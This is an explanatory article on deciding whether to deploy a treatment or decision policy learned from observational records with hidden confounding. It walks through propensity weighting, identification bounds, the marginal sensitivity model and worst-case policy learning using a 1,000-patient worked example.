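# When to withhold a policy learned from confounded or partially observed data

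## The decision and the data behind it

Off-policy learning uses records of past decisions to find a new rule for making such decisions. A hospital has charts of past treatments, a car company has logs of human driving, and a recommendation service has years of clicks. In each case, an algorithm can look for a rule that would have done better than the original decisions, without experimenting on anyone. But the records contain only the outcomes of those decisions, and they usually leave out some of what the decision makers knew. Even a careful analysis may therefore not establish how good the new rule would be, and somebody still has to decide whether to use it.

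*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule for when to add vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, for intensive-care patients with septic shock who are already receiving another such drug. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the rule on the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Among 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals, it would have started vasopressin in 87%, compared with the 31% in whom doctors started it. In estimates from the records, the rule did better than the doctors, and patients whose care matched it had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). However, the data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, either of which could affect both treatment and survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues want randomised trials before anyone uses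 the rule at the bedside.

*ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians that uses this study as its example, adds that the benefit is larger than expected from earlier evidence. Pooled trials of vasopressin-type drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials tested the drugs, not this rule for timing them, so the mismatch is a reason for caution but does not refute the result.

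### Records, policies and values

A logged record has three parts. X is what the chart contains about the case, A is the action, and Y is the outcome. With a single treatment, A is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one, and Y can be 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, so higher is better. (Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, a paper that much later work builds on, count outcomes as losses, which turns the signs round.)

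Each patient has two *potential outcomes*, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. The patient's record contains only the one that occurred. The other is counterfactual, so better record-keeping cannot recover it. The notation also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect other patients' outcomes, which is reasonable for a blood-pressure drug but less so for a vaccine.

A *policy* π is a rule that maps X to an action, or to a probability π(a | X) for each action a. "Treat everyone" is a policy. The *behaviour policy* is whatever the doctors actually did while the records accumulated, including any use they made of things they never wrote down. The *candidate policy* is the one that the learner proposes. The *value* of a policy is the average outcome if it made all the decisions:

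V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) · Y(a) ]

and the *gain* is the candidate's value minus the behaviour policy's. Half of that subtraction is easy. The behaviour policy did make all the decisions in the log, so the average logged outcome estimates its value directly, whatever the doctors knew or failed to record.

The candidate's value is harder, since the candidate has never made a decision. Estimating it from another policy's records is *off-policy evaluation*, and the classic method is inverse propensity weighting:

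V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) · Yᵢ / e(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)

Here n is the number of records and e(a | x), the *propensity*, is the share of patients with chart x who received action a. The numerator is larger the more likely the candidate policy is to choose the action in the record. Dividing by the propensity scales the record up to stand in for similar patients who received something else. If doctors treated one in four patients of some type, then when we evaluate a policy of treating everyone, each treated patient of that type counts four times, to represent themselves and three untreated patients.

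The method requires doctors to have taken each relevant action at least sometimes. If they almost never took one, a few patients get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable. Among patients with the same chart, the doctor's choice must also have been unrelated to how the patient would fare under either action. This assumption is called *unconfoundedness*, and Kallus and Zhou stress that the data can never verify it, because checking it would require the outcomes patients would have had under the actions they didn't receive.

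### Knowledge that never reached the chart

A doctor sees two patients with the same age, blood pressure and laboratory results. One looks grey and is slow to answer questions, so the doctor treats only that patient. The records now contain two identical cases with different treatments and no explanation for the difference. If looking grey also predicts a poor recovery, the doctor's impression is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the action and the outcome.

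The damage is easiest to see by writing U for the hidden factor and setting two averages side by side, as da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, do in slightly different notation:

Recovery among patients who received action a: E[Y | x, a] = Σᵤ E[Y | x, a, u] · P(u | x, a)

Recovery if everyone with chart x received it: E[Y(a) | x] = Σᵤ E[Y | x, a, u] · P(u | x)

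Both lines average the same recovery rates but weight them differently. The first weights each level of U by how common it is among patients with that chart who received the action, and the second by how common it is among all patients with that chart. If a doctor treats mostly the sickest patients, the first average overrepresents people who would have done badly anyway, and a useful treatment can look harmful. If a doctor is good at picking patients who will respond, the treatment looks better than it would be for everybody. The error can therefore be in either direction, and we can't tell which from the records.

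Errors of this kind have changed medical practice. Kallus and Zhou give the example of hormone replacement therapy, which doctors came to prescribe partly to prevent heart disease. In the observational arm of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, women on the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. The investigators had to stop the hormone arm of the parallel randomised trial early because the treated women had dangerously high rates of heart disease.

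There is also direct evidence that doctors act on information missing from an algorithm's inputs. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors had either admitted or sent home. They paired patients who were identical on all nine inputs to a standard risk score, then checked whether swapping the decisions within each pair would produce more or fewer errors. If doctors had relied only on those nine inputs and chance, swaps would have reduced errors about as often as they increased them. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping increased errors in 42 and reduced them in 2.

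Yet a simple cut-off on the score was right for 79% of patients, while the doctors were right for only 55%, largely because they admitted so many people who turned out not to need it. An algorithm can outperform doctors on average and still lack information they have, so hidden confounding alone is not a reason to prefer the doctors' decisions. The swap test is also limited because it treats admission as a prediction that doesn't change the outcome. If a treatment works, decisions and outcomes would be correlated even if the doctor knew nothing beyond the chart, so the test cannot be used to determine whether treatment records are confounded.

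*Partial observability* is a related difficulty that unfolds over time. A patient in intensive care has a true condition, such as how far an infection has spread, that no instrument measures. The chart contains a series of blood pressure, lactate and temperature readings, each a noisy indication of that condition. Six hours of falling readings may be much more informative than one low reading, so a sensible policy uses the history as well as the latest reading. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden state changes in response to actions and produces observations.

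Noisy readings cause confounding only when the doctors saw more of the true state than the chart recorded. If the doctors also had only the readings, the recorded history explains their choices, and weighting can use that history in place of X. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019) defines the behaviour policy as acting on the hidden state and the policy under evaluation as acting only on the observable history. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) uses a similar set-up and notes that standard methods would recover the policy's value if the hidden state were in the data.

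### Two reasons for a wide interval

An honest estimate of a candidate's value comes with an interval, and the interval can be wide for two quite separate reasons.

One problem is sampling error. A recovery rate of 70% among 500 treated patients has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. Among 50,000 patients, the margin falls to about 0.4 points. More records of the same kind reduce this error at a predictable rate.

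The other problem is lack of identification, which more records cannot fix. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the distinction to a thought experiment that the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed in 1949. Suppose a researcher already knew the full probability distribution of the observations, as if the sample were infinite. Whatever the researcher still could not determine is a problem of identification. With unlimited hospital charts, for example, a researcher could learn exactly how often doctors treat and how often treated patients recover, but not how untreated patients would have done under treatment, because each untreated patient's chart records only the outcome without it.

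Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* that hidden factors can make it impossible to determine a policy's value from logged data. They construct two worlds with different hidden factors and behaviour policies that respond to those factors differently. The logs from both worlds have exactly the same distribution, so no analysis of the logs can determine which world produced them, yet the same candidate policy has a different value in each.

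In such a case, even unlimited data can only give a range, called the *identified interval*, which contains all the values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. The interval tends to be very wide without assumptions about the doctors' hidden knowledge. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) narrows it in a common way, by assuming a limit, Γ, on how strongly hidden factors influenced the logged decisions.

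A hospital that confuses the two sources of width may buy another million charts to solve an identification problem, and it will only get a more precise estimate of the same wide range. Ordinary confidence intervals make this mistake easier because they cover sampling error alone. In the vasopressin study, the rule's advantage over the doctors was 31 on the study's reward scale, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. More patients would have narrowed that interval but added no information about where the infections came from.

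### Deploy, keep, or keep and randomise

A decision-maker with such an estimate can deploy the candidate policy, keep current practice, or keep current practice while collecting randomised data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of guarantees for learned policies, treats off-policy evaluation as a check before deployment. It recommends deploying the candidate if the interval for its value is narrow and lies above the value of the behaviour policy, and keeping current practice or gathering more data if the interval is wide or overlaps that value. But even a wide interval supports deployment if it lies wholly above the value of current practice and the assumptions behind it hold.

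The advice to gather more data also needs care because, according to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), identification problems can be solved only with stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. Steier therefore suggests recording variables that previously went unrecorded, or running prospective randomised studies, in which chance rather than a doctor's private impression determines the action.

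Keeping current practice, or *abstaining*, is a decision with consequences for patients. Between 28% and 43% of the patients in the external vasopressin data died in hospital, so if the rule does save lives, each month without it means avoidable deaths. Medical convention tends to obscure this harm. Manski points out that trials usually allow a 5% chance of adopting an innovation that is no better than the status quo, but a 10–20% chance of missing one that is better. He adds that nothing in the theory of testing justifies this imbalance or accounts for how much patients lose in either case. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) quantifies the cost of deferring a recommendation and collecting further evidence. Its measure, the abstention value, is the most that further experimentation could cost and still be worth doing.

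### A thousand patients

In a small example, a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same illness. Doctors treated half of them, using their own judgement to decide whom to treat. For now, we ignore any differences among patients that the chart records.

| Group | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate with treatment | Recovery rate without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 500 | 350 | 70% | not observed |
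| Untreated | 500 | 250 | not observed | 50% |

Of the 1,000 patients, 600 recovered, so the value of current practice is 60%. The candidate policy treats everyone. Doctors treated half the patients, so the propensity of treatment is one half, and inverse propensity weighting counts each treated patient twice. The 350 recoveries among treated patients become 700 in 1,000, which gives the candidate policy an estimated value of 70%. The naive estimate of the gain is therefore 10 percentage points.

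If the estimate of 70% is right, keeping current practice forgoes 100 recoveries among the next 1,000 patients. If it is wrong, deploying the policy gives the treatment to about 500 more people in every 1,000, and it may do little for them or harm them. The estimate assumes that the 500 untreated patients would also have recovered at a rate of 70% if treated. Doctors may have left them untreated because they looked too frail for the treatment, or because they looked likely to recover without it. The decision depends on these patients' recovery rate under treatment, which nobody observed.

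## Comparing the new policy with current practice

Current practice is the natural baseline for judging the candidate policy, because it is what patients will get if nothing changes. The hospital can also estimate its value by averaging the logged outcomes, even if there is hidden confounding. In the running example, that estimate is 60%, with a sampling error of plus or minus three percentage points.

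Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, build a method on this advantage. They study a rule that recommends bail conditions to judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, and search for the replacement with the highest worst-case value. Because the existing rule's value is a single number, this search also minimises the largest possible loss relative to that rule. If the existing rule is among the options and the assumptions hold, the chosen rule cannot be worse. For the overall bail recommendation, the data were too noisy to support a change, so the method kept the existing rule.

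The 60% describes the period when the hospital collected the records. If the hospital has since hired new doctors, adopted a new guideline or begun to admit sicker patients, the figure no longer gives the value of current practice, and the comparison needs newer records.

Some studies use a fixed rule as the baseline instead. Kallus and Zhou measure improvement over rules such as treating everyone or treating no one, and note that the choice of baseline changes which policy their method selects. A fixed rule can be the right comparison, such as when a drug is new and the default is to withhold it. But nobody followed such a rule during the recorded period, so its value is uncertain too. For "treat no one", the charts show that 250 of the 500 untreated patients recovered, but not how many of the 500 treated patients would have recovered without treatment. The rule's value could be anywhere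 from 25%, if none of them would have recovered, to 75%, if all of them would have.

### A fitted copy of the doctors is a different policy

A hospital might try to capture current practice by training a model to predict the doctors' action from the chart, which is called behaviour cloning. The model could serve as a baseline, or as the default when the candidate policy makes no recommendation. But even if it exactly reproduces the treatment rate for every type of chart, it picks at random which patients with identical charts to treat, whereas the doctors used information that isn't in the chart.

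*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example from driving. Drones film a highway, and the footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights. In a simplified model, the right acceleration depends on the tail light of the car ahead. The human driver sees the light, always responds correctly and scores 1. In the drone data, the driver's choices look like coin flips, so a policy that imitates them perfectly also chooses at random and scores 0.5.

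The same thing happens in the running example. Doctors treated half the patients and we are ignoring differences between charts, so the copy treats each patient with probability one half. On average, it makes the same choice as the doctor for 500 of the 1,000 patients, and 300 of those recovered. For the other 500 it does the opposite, and we don't know how many would have recovered. The copy's recovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 80%, although the doctors it copies achieved 60%.

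Levis, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) show in *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* that this uncertainty generally remains even when such a policy matches the observed treatment rates exactly. They propose policies that start from the doctor's own choice and change it as rarely as possible. Suppose the hospital wants to treat 60% of patients instead of 50%. If it uses a lottery to give every patient a 60% chance of treatment, it reverses about 500 of the doctors' decisions, and the value could be anywhere from 31% to 81%. It could instead follow the doctors and also treat one in five of the patients they would have left untreated. That changes only 100 decisions, so the value must lie between 55% and 65%.

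Zhang and colleagues prove that copying reproduces the expert's performance if the copier sees everything the expert used, or if whatever the copier misses affects the outcome only through the expert's action. An exact copy is easy in Dane County, where the existing rule is a published points formula, but no such formula exists for a doctor's impression of a patient.

For the hospital, abstaining has to mean handing the case back to a doctor who can examine the patient. Using a model of the doctors' decisions instead would be a new policy whose value is uncertain. According to *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022), a guarantee of doing no worse than the status quo no longer holds if the set of rules the learner can choose from excludes the status quo. A set limited to rules that use only the chart excludes the current practice of any doctor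 who uses other information, so the hospital must add "leave it to the doctor" as an explicit option during learning.

Even the best rule based only on the chart can do worse than the doctors. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2022) gives a toy example where the best chart-only rule scores 0.4, while the people who made the logged decisions score 0.6 because they respond to a hidden factor. A rule that also uses their intended action as an input scores 1.0, since the intention reveals the hidden factor. The best rule of this kind can never do worse than the people or the best chart-only rule, because it could always follow the intention or ignore it.

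That rule is hard to find because it depends on how patients would have fared under actions they did not receive. It also requires doctors to keep forming their own judgement, and *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) points out that people have little incentive to do so when an algorithm makes the decisions.

### Bounding the gain directly

When the baseline's value is also uncertain, it is stricter than necessary to compute a separate interval for each policy and require the candidate's interval to lie entirely above the baseline's, because some of the same unknowns affect both policies.

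To see how much this matters, take the coin-flipping copy as the baseline and "treat everyone" as the candidate. Let q be the share of untreated patients who would have recovered with treatment, and r the share of treated patients who would have recovered without it. In percentage points, the two values are:

Treat everyone: 35 + 50q

Coin-flipping copy: 30 + 25q + 25r

With q and r anywhere between 0 and 1, the candidate's value ranges from 35% to 85% and the copy's from 30% to 80%. Subtracting the copy's formula from the candidate's gives 5 + 25q − 25r, so the difference is between −20 and +30 points. Subtracting opposite ends of the two ranges would give a wider interval, −45 to +55, because it lets q take different values in the two formulas. The −45 requires q to be 0 in the candidate's formula and 1 in the copy's, as if the same patients would never recover when the candidate treats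 them and always recover when the copy does. Subtracting the formulas first halves the width of the interval without new data or assumptions.

Zhang, Weiss and colleagues (2020) illustrate the error in *Selecting and Ranking Individualized Treatment Rules with Unmeasured Confounding* by comparing a policy with itself. The difference in value is zero, but separate intervals make it look uncertain. They therefore rank one policy above another only when the interval for the difference in value supports that ranking.

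*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to settings where the score of current practice is also uncertain. A clinic learns who has a disease only among the people it tests, so it cannot work out how accurate its past decisions were. But if neither the doctors nor the proposed algorithm would test a patient, that patient's true condition affects both accuracy scores equally and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Estimating the difference directly, rather than each score separately, therefore reduces uncertainty, and Guerdan and colleagues prove that the reduction grows with the uncertainty about such patients.

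Guerdan and colleagues tried both methods on a synthetic version of about 48,000 records from a care programme, comparing physicians who had seen a risk score with the score alone. They measured the share of patients turned away who were correctly turned away. Under an assumed limit on hidden confounding, the direct interval showed that the score alone performed worse in every subgroup except White patients under 65. Separate intervals were conclusive only for patients aged 65 and over. They do not treat the result as a finding about the real programme, but it shows that the choice of method can determine whether a comparison is conclusive.

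This double counting does not arise when the baseline is current practice and the log contains its outcomes, because the baseline's value is then a single number. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats worst-case value and worst-case improvement as separate criteria. The two criteria rank policies identically when the baseline is current practice, but may rank them differently when it is a fixed rule or a fitted copy of current practice.

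### Why records alone never justify a change

We can now ask what the records establish about the gain over current practice if we assume nothing about the doctors' hidden knowledge. The candidate sometimes repeats the logged action and sometimes departs from it, so its value has two parts:

V(π) = E[ π(A | X) · Y ] + E[ Σ_{a ≠ A} π(a | X) · Y(a) ]

Here π(A | X) is the probability that the candidate picks the action in the record. When it does, the outcome is the logged one, Y. When it picks something else, the outcome is unknown, but it cannot be lower than y_min, the worst outcome on the scale. Putting y_min in place of every unknown outcome gives the lower end of the candidate's value:

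L(π) = E[ π(A | X) · Y + (1 − π(A | X)) · y_min ]

Subtracting the value of current practice, E[Y], leaves the lower end of the gain:

L(π) − E[Y] = −E[ (1 − π(A | X)) · (Y − y_min) ]

In the last expectation, 1 − π(A | X) is a probability and Y − y_min is how far an outcome is above the worst one. Neither can be negative, so the lower end of the gain is never above zero. It equals zero only if the candidate always chooses the logged action when that action led to an outcome better than the worst one.

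Better analysis or more patient charts cannot raise this bound, because the records are fully consistent with every rejected action leading to the worst possible outcome. If that were true, the doctors would have made the best choice for every patient. A hospital that makes no assumptions and deploys a policy only when the lower bound on its gain is above zero will therefore never deploy one.

In the running example, the worst case for "treat everyone" is that none of the 500 untreated patients would have recovered with treatment. The only recoveries would then be the 350 logged among treated patients, for a value of 35%. In the best case, all 500 would have recovered, for a total of 850 recoveries and a value of 85%. The table compares this candidate with the other policies.

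| Policy | Value | Gain over current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 60% | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 35% to 85% | −25 to +25 points |
| Treat no one | 25% to 75% | −35 to +15 points |
| Coin-flipping copy | 30% to 80% | −30 to +20 points |

The interval includes the naive estimate of +10 points for "treat everyone", but it also includes a 10-point loss. The sign depends on whether more than half of the untreated patients would have recovered with treatment, which the records don't show.

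The upper end of the interval for the gain can never be below zero either, so we cannot prove from the records that the candidate is worse than current practice. Because the interval always includes zero, it can't distinguish a good candidate from a bad one, and the resulting advice to abstain is a weak argument against any particular policy. The interval does limit how much the candidate could gain or lose, because its width is the share of decisions on which the candidate differs from the doctors, multiplied by the range of the outcome scale. A policy that changes one decision in ten can therefore lower the recovery rate by at most ten percentage points.

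The proof assumes that the worst outcome is equally bad under every action. If the outcome measure also includes the cost of treatment, the records can sometimes justify a change. Suppose doctors gave an expensive drug to every patient with a certain chart and all of them died. Withholding the drug could not have led to more deaths and would have saved money.

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) credits these bounds to James Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990, who derived them independently. They bounded the average effect of a treatment, which is the value of treating everyone minus the value of treating no one. For a yes-or-no outcome, that interval is always 100 points wide and always includes zero; in the running example, it is −40 to +60. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the underlying idea to William Cochran, who in 1953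 considered filling in missing survey answers with the most extreme values but gave up the method because the results were often so conservative. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies the idea to a policy's value, substituting the lowest and highest possible questionnaire scores for reviews that nobody wrote.

Cole, Hudgens and Edwards (2016) show in *A Fundamental Equivalence between Randomized Experiments and Observational Studies* that, without further assumptions, a complete observational study of two treatments gives an interval exactly as wide as the one from a randomised trial missing half the outcomes in each arm for unknown reasons. This helps explain why such large datasets can establish so little. The observational study records an outcome for every patient, but only under the treatment that patient received, and without randomisation we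 cannot assume that one group's outcomes show how the other group would have fared under the same treatment.

### What can narrow the interval

An assumption can narrow the interval without settling the decision. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) considers Manski's 1997 assumption that the treatment never harms anyone. In the running example, the 250 untreated patients who recovered would also have recovered with treatment, so the gain from treating everyone would lie between 0 and +25 points. This strong assumption rules out a loss but does not establish a gain. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how far each narrows the interval, so readers can see which ones the conclusion depends on.

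One common approach is to assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors could have influenced the doctors' choices. Another is to find an instrument, something that shifts which treatment patients receive but affects their outcomes in no other way. In *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), bounds from an instrument remained valid however strong the confounding became, although they widened. Proxies, recorded variables that reflect the hidden factor, can also help. The hospital can also randomise some treatment decisions to learn how patients like those the doctors left untreated fare when treated.

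## Bounding the gain when hidden confounding is limited

The interval of −25 to +25 points for treating everyone includes some far-fetched cases. The lower end, for example, is possible only if the doctors used unrecorded information to treat every patient the drug could help. Assuming a limit on how far such information could have shifted their choices excludes these cases and narrows the interval.

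### The marginal sensitivity model

The statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed a widely used limit of this kind, the *marginal sensitivity model*, in 2006. It compares two probabilities of treatment. The nominal propensity e(x) is the chance of treatment given the chart alone. The true propensity e\*(x, u) also takes the hidden factor u into account, so nobody can estimate it from records that omit u. The model assumes that the odds of treatment, meaning the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment, differ between the two by at most a factor of Γ:

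1/Γ ≤ [ e\*(x, u) / (1 − e\*(x, u)) ] ÷ [ e(x) / (1 − e(x)) ] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the two propensities are equal and there is no hidden confounding. In the running example, doctors treated half the patients, so the nominal odds are 1. With Γ = 1.5, the true odds are between 1/1.5 and 1.5, so any patient's chance of treatment was between 40% and 60%. With Γ = 2, it was between one third and two thirds. The hospital can't determine the right value of Γ from the records, so it has to choose one on other grounds.

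The model restricts only the link between the hidden factor and the treatment decision. The hidden factor can predict recovery to any degree, and in the worst case it does so perfectly. The model does exclude a doctor who always acts on the hidden factor. If a doctor treats every patient who looks grey and no others, the true odds of treatment are infinite for the grey patients and zero for the rest, and no finite Γ covers them.

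An older model by Paul Rosenbaum also uses the symbol Γ, but it compares two patients with the same chart rather than one patient with the average for that chart. Kallus and Zhou note that the same value of Γ generally means different things in the two models, so a hospital should not take a value chosen for one and use it in the other.

The limit on the odds becomes a limit on the weights in inverse propensity weighting. A treated patient's nominal weight is w = 1/e. Subtracting one gives w − 1 = (1 − e)/e, which is the number of untreated patients with the same chart for each treated one. A treated patient with weight w therefore represents themselves and w − 1 untreated patients. The correct weight, W = 1/e\*, has the same form: W − 1 = (1 − e\*)/e\*. Since the odds can change by at most a factor of Γ, W − 1 must lie between (w − 1)/Γ and Γ(w − 1). Adding one back gives the limits:

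1 + (w − 1)/Γ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Γ(w − 1)

The same limits apply to untreated patients, whose nominal weight is 1/(1 − e).

The correct weights must also make the treated patients with a given chart represent all the patients with that chart, neither more nor fewer. This follows from the definition of a propensity, so it adds no assumption, but it tightens the bounds noticeably.

### The gain at two values of Γ

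In the running example, w is 2, so each treated patient nominally represents one untreated patient. With Γ = 1.5, a treated patient can represent between two thirds and one and a half untreated patients.

In the worst case for "treat everyone", the 150 treated patients who did not recover each represent 1.5 untreated patients, the most allowed, for a total of 225. The 350 treated patients who recovered must then represent the other 275 untreated patients, or about 0.79 each, which is within the limits. Treating everyone would therefore produce 350 + 275 = 625 recoveries, a value of 62.5% and a gain of 2.5 percentage points over current practice.

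In the best case, the 150 who did not recover represent only 100 untreated patients. The other 400 would have recovered with treatment, for a total of 750 recoveries and a gain of 15 points. The same steps with Γ = 2 give 550 recoveries in the worst case and 775 in the best.

| Γ | Limits on each treated patient's weight | Value of "treat everyone" | Gain over current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
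| 1 | 2 | 70% | +10 points |
| 1.5 | 1.67 to 2.5 | 62.5% to 75% | +2.5 to +15 points |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 55% to 77.5% | −5 to +17.5 points |
| No limit | 1 or more | 35% to 85% | −25 to +25 points |

These intervals are *sharp*, meaning that they contain exactly the values compatible with the records and the assumed Γ. Ignoring sampling error, "treat everyone" beats current practice under every pattern of hidden confounding that Γ = 1.5 allows. At Γ = 2, it could result in five fewer recoveries per hundred patients than current practice.

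Jacob Dorn and Kevin Guo established the general rule for the worst case, and later work builds on it. Among patients with the same chart and the same action, the worst outcomes receive the highest permitted weight and the rest receive the lowest. For the weights to sum to the correct total, the high-weight group must make up 1/(1 + Γ) of the patients. At Γ = 1.5, that is 40% of the 500 treated patients, or the 150 who did not recover and 50 who did. These 200 patients receive a weight of 2.5 each, and the other 300 receive 1.67. Each group then represents 500 patients, for a total of 1,000, and the patients who recovered represent 625 of them.

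### Learning a policy against the worst case

So far the candidate policy has been fixed. Kallus and Zhou use the weight limits to choose the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a baseline rule π₀. They work with losses, so the signs below are the reverse of theirs.

The method begins by estimating the nominal propensities, for example with logistic regression, and computing the weight limits for every record. For a policy π and a set of weights W, the estimated gain is:

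G(π; W) = Σₐ { Σᵢ Wᵢ · [π(a | Xᵢ) − π₀(a | Xᵢ)] · Yᵢ } / { Σᵢ Wᵢ }

Both inner sums run over the patients who received action a. An outcome counts in the candidate's favour if the candidate is more likely than the baseline to choose the recorded action, and against it if the candidate is less likely to. Dividing by the sum of the weights is called *normalising*. The worst-case gain is the lowest value of G over all weights within the limits.

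Kallus and Zhou prove that we can find the worst-case weights by sorting, even when thousands of records each have a weight that can vary. Within each action group, we rank the records by their score, [π(a | Xᵢ) − π₀(a | Xᵢ)] · Yᵢ, from lowest to highest. The worst-case weights are at their upper limit for every record below some cut-off and at their lower limit for every record above it. As the cut-off moves up the ranking, the estimate falls to a single lowest point and then rises, so a short search is enough to find the worst case.

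Because current practice is not a fixed rule π₀, we use the same calculation to find a lower limit for the value of "treat everyone", then subtract current practice's known 60%. The ranking puts the 150 treated patients who did not recover first, followed by the 350 who did. At Γ = 1.5, the lowest estimate has its cut-off between the two groups, which gives them total weights of 375 and 583. The estimated value is then 583 out of 958, or 60.9%, so the lower end of the gain is +0.9 points, compared with +2.5 for the sharp interval.

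Kallus and Zhou use this calculation to search for a policy, usually a logistic one, in which the probability of treatment varies smoothly with the chart. At each step, the algorithm finds the worst-case weights for the current policy and adjusts the policy slightly to do better under those weights. Because it can settle on a policy that is only the best among similar ones, they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. For decision trees, they use integer programming.

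The basic method lets every patient's weight be as unfavourable as the limits permit, which makes sense if everyone's treatment depended on something unrecorded. If only a few patients had unusual hidden risks, the analyst can use a less cautious version that also caps the average distance between the weights and their nominal values.

### When the method returns to the baseline

The baseline's gain over itself is zero on every record, so its worst-case gain is also zero. If the search finds no policy with a positive worst-case gain, Kallus and Zhou's method returns the baseline, which is a form of abstaining.

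The protection is only as good as the baseline, which in their experiments is "treat no one". If our hospital used that baseline, returning to it would mean withdrawing the drug from the half of patients who now receive it. At Γ = 1.5, by the same arithmetic as before, the value of "treat no one" lies between 41.7% and 58.3%. Doctors already achieve 60%, so returning to the baseline would be worse than current practice even at the top of that range.

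Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the policy defer to the current decision-maker. The logged outcomes directly measure the value of deferring, so estimating it requires no weights.

### What the improvement theorem guarantees

Kallus and Zhou prove a guarantee for samples of any size. Write π̂ for the learned policy and Ĝ for its worst-case gain, computed from n records. With probability at least 1 − δ:

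V(π̂) − V(π₀) ≥ Ĝ − [(B·K + 3)/ν] · √(2L/n)

B is a limit on the size of the outcomes, K grows with the flexibility of the set of policies, and ν is the smallest true probability of any action. L is a logarithm that increases slowly as we demand more certainty. If the baseline is in the set of policies, Ĝ cannot be negative, so the learned policy can be worse than the baseline by at most the last term. That term shrinks as records accumulate, even with hidden confounding. The hospital can check whether Ĝ is clearly positive, which would be evidence of a real improvement.

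The guarantee has several conditions:

- The correct weights lie within the limits, so Γ must be large enough.
- Outcomes are bounded.
- Every patient had at least probability ν of receiving each action, even taking the hidden factor into account.
- The set of policies has limited flexibility, as linear rules and shallow decision trees do.
- The nominal propensities are known. If the hospital estimates them, their errors add a further term, which shrinks as the estimates improve.

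The condition on Γ is the one that the hospital cannot verify from the data. If the confounding is stronger than the hospital assumed, the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

The formula is also much too cautious to use as a test. For a yes-or-no outcome, 1,000 records, 95% certainty and ν = 0.4, the last term exceeds 80 percentage points even if K is zero. The theorem shows that the method becomes reliable as data accumulate, but a hospital needs a tighter confidence bound to decide whether to use a particular policy.

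### The constraint behind the looser bound

The gap between +0.9 and +2.5 points comes from requiring the weights to total 1,000. In the normalised calculation, the treated patients' weights total 958, although they should represent 1,000 people. Dividing by 958 is the same as scaling every weight up by about 4% and then dividing by 1,000. This gives the patients who did not recover an effective weight of 2.61, which is above the limit of 2.5, so the calculation allows more confounding than Γ = 1.5 permits. Requiring a total of 1,000 moves the cut-off from 150 patients to 200 and raises the value from 60.9% to 62.5%.

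Kallus and Zhou prove that their interval is sharp, but only for the set of possibilities they define. According to a footnote in their paper, that set lets an unknown common factor rescale all the propensity limits for an action. It is therefore larger than the set that the marginal sensitivity model allows, so the interval is wider than necessary for that model.

Jin and colleagues point to another loss of precision when charts differ. The weights must average correctly for every kind of chart, but the earlier method at most constrains them across the whole sample. Its worst case can therefore give extra weight to elderly patients, as if the hospital had treated a much older population, even though the charts record patients' ages. In the running example all the charts are alike, so only the total matters.

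A loose bound is still valid, so it won't make a harmful policy look safe, but it can lead the hospital to reject a policy that the records support. At Γ = 1.6, for example, the sharp lower bound on the gain from treating everyone is +1.0 points, while the normalised calculation gives −0.7. With the same records and the same assumption, a hospital that deploys only when the lower bound is positive would deploy the policy using the sharp bound and withhold it using the normalised one.

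### Sharp bounds that are easier to estimate

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* and Jin and colleagues both replace the repeated search for worst-case weights with a formula. For each chart x and action a, they use the 1/(1 + Γ) rule to calculate μ⁻(x, a), the lowest average outcome compatible with the records and Γ. The worst-case value of any policy is then:

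V⁻(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) · μ⁻(X, a) ]

This bound is sharp when there are two treatments. Since μ⁻ does not depend on the policy, the learner can estimate it once and then search for a policy with ordinary software, such as a decision-tree package.

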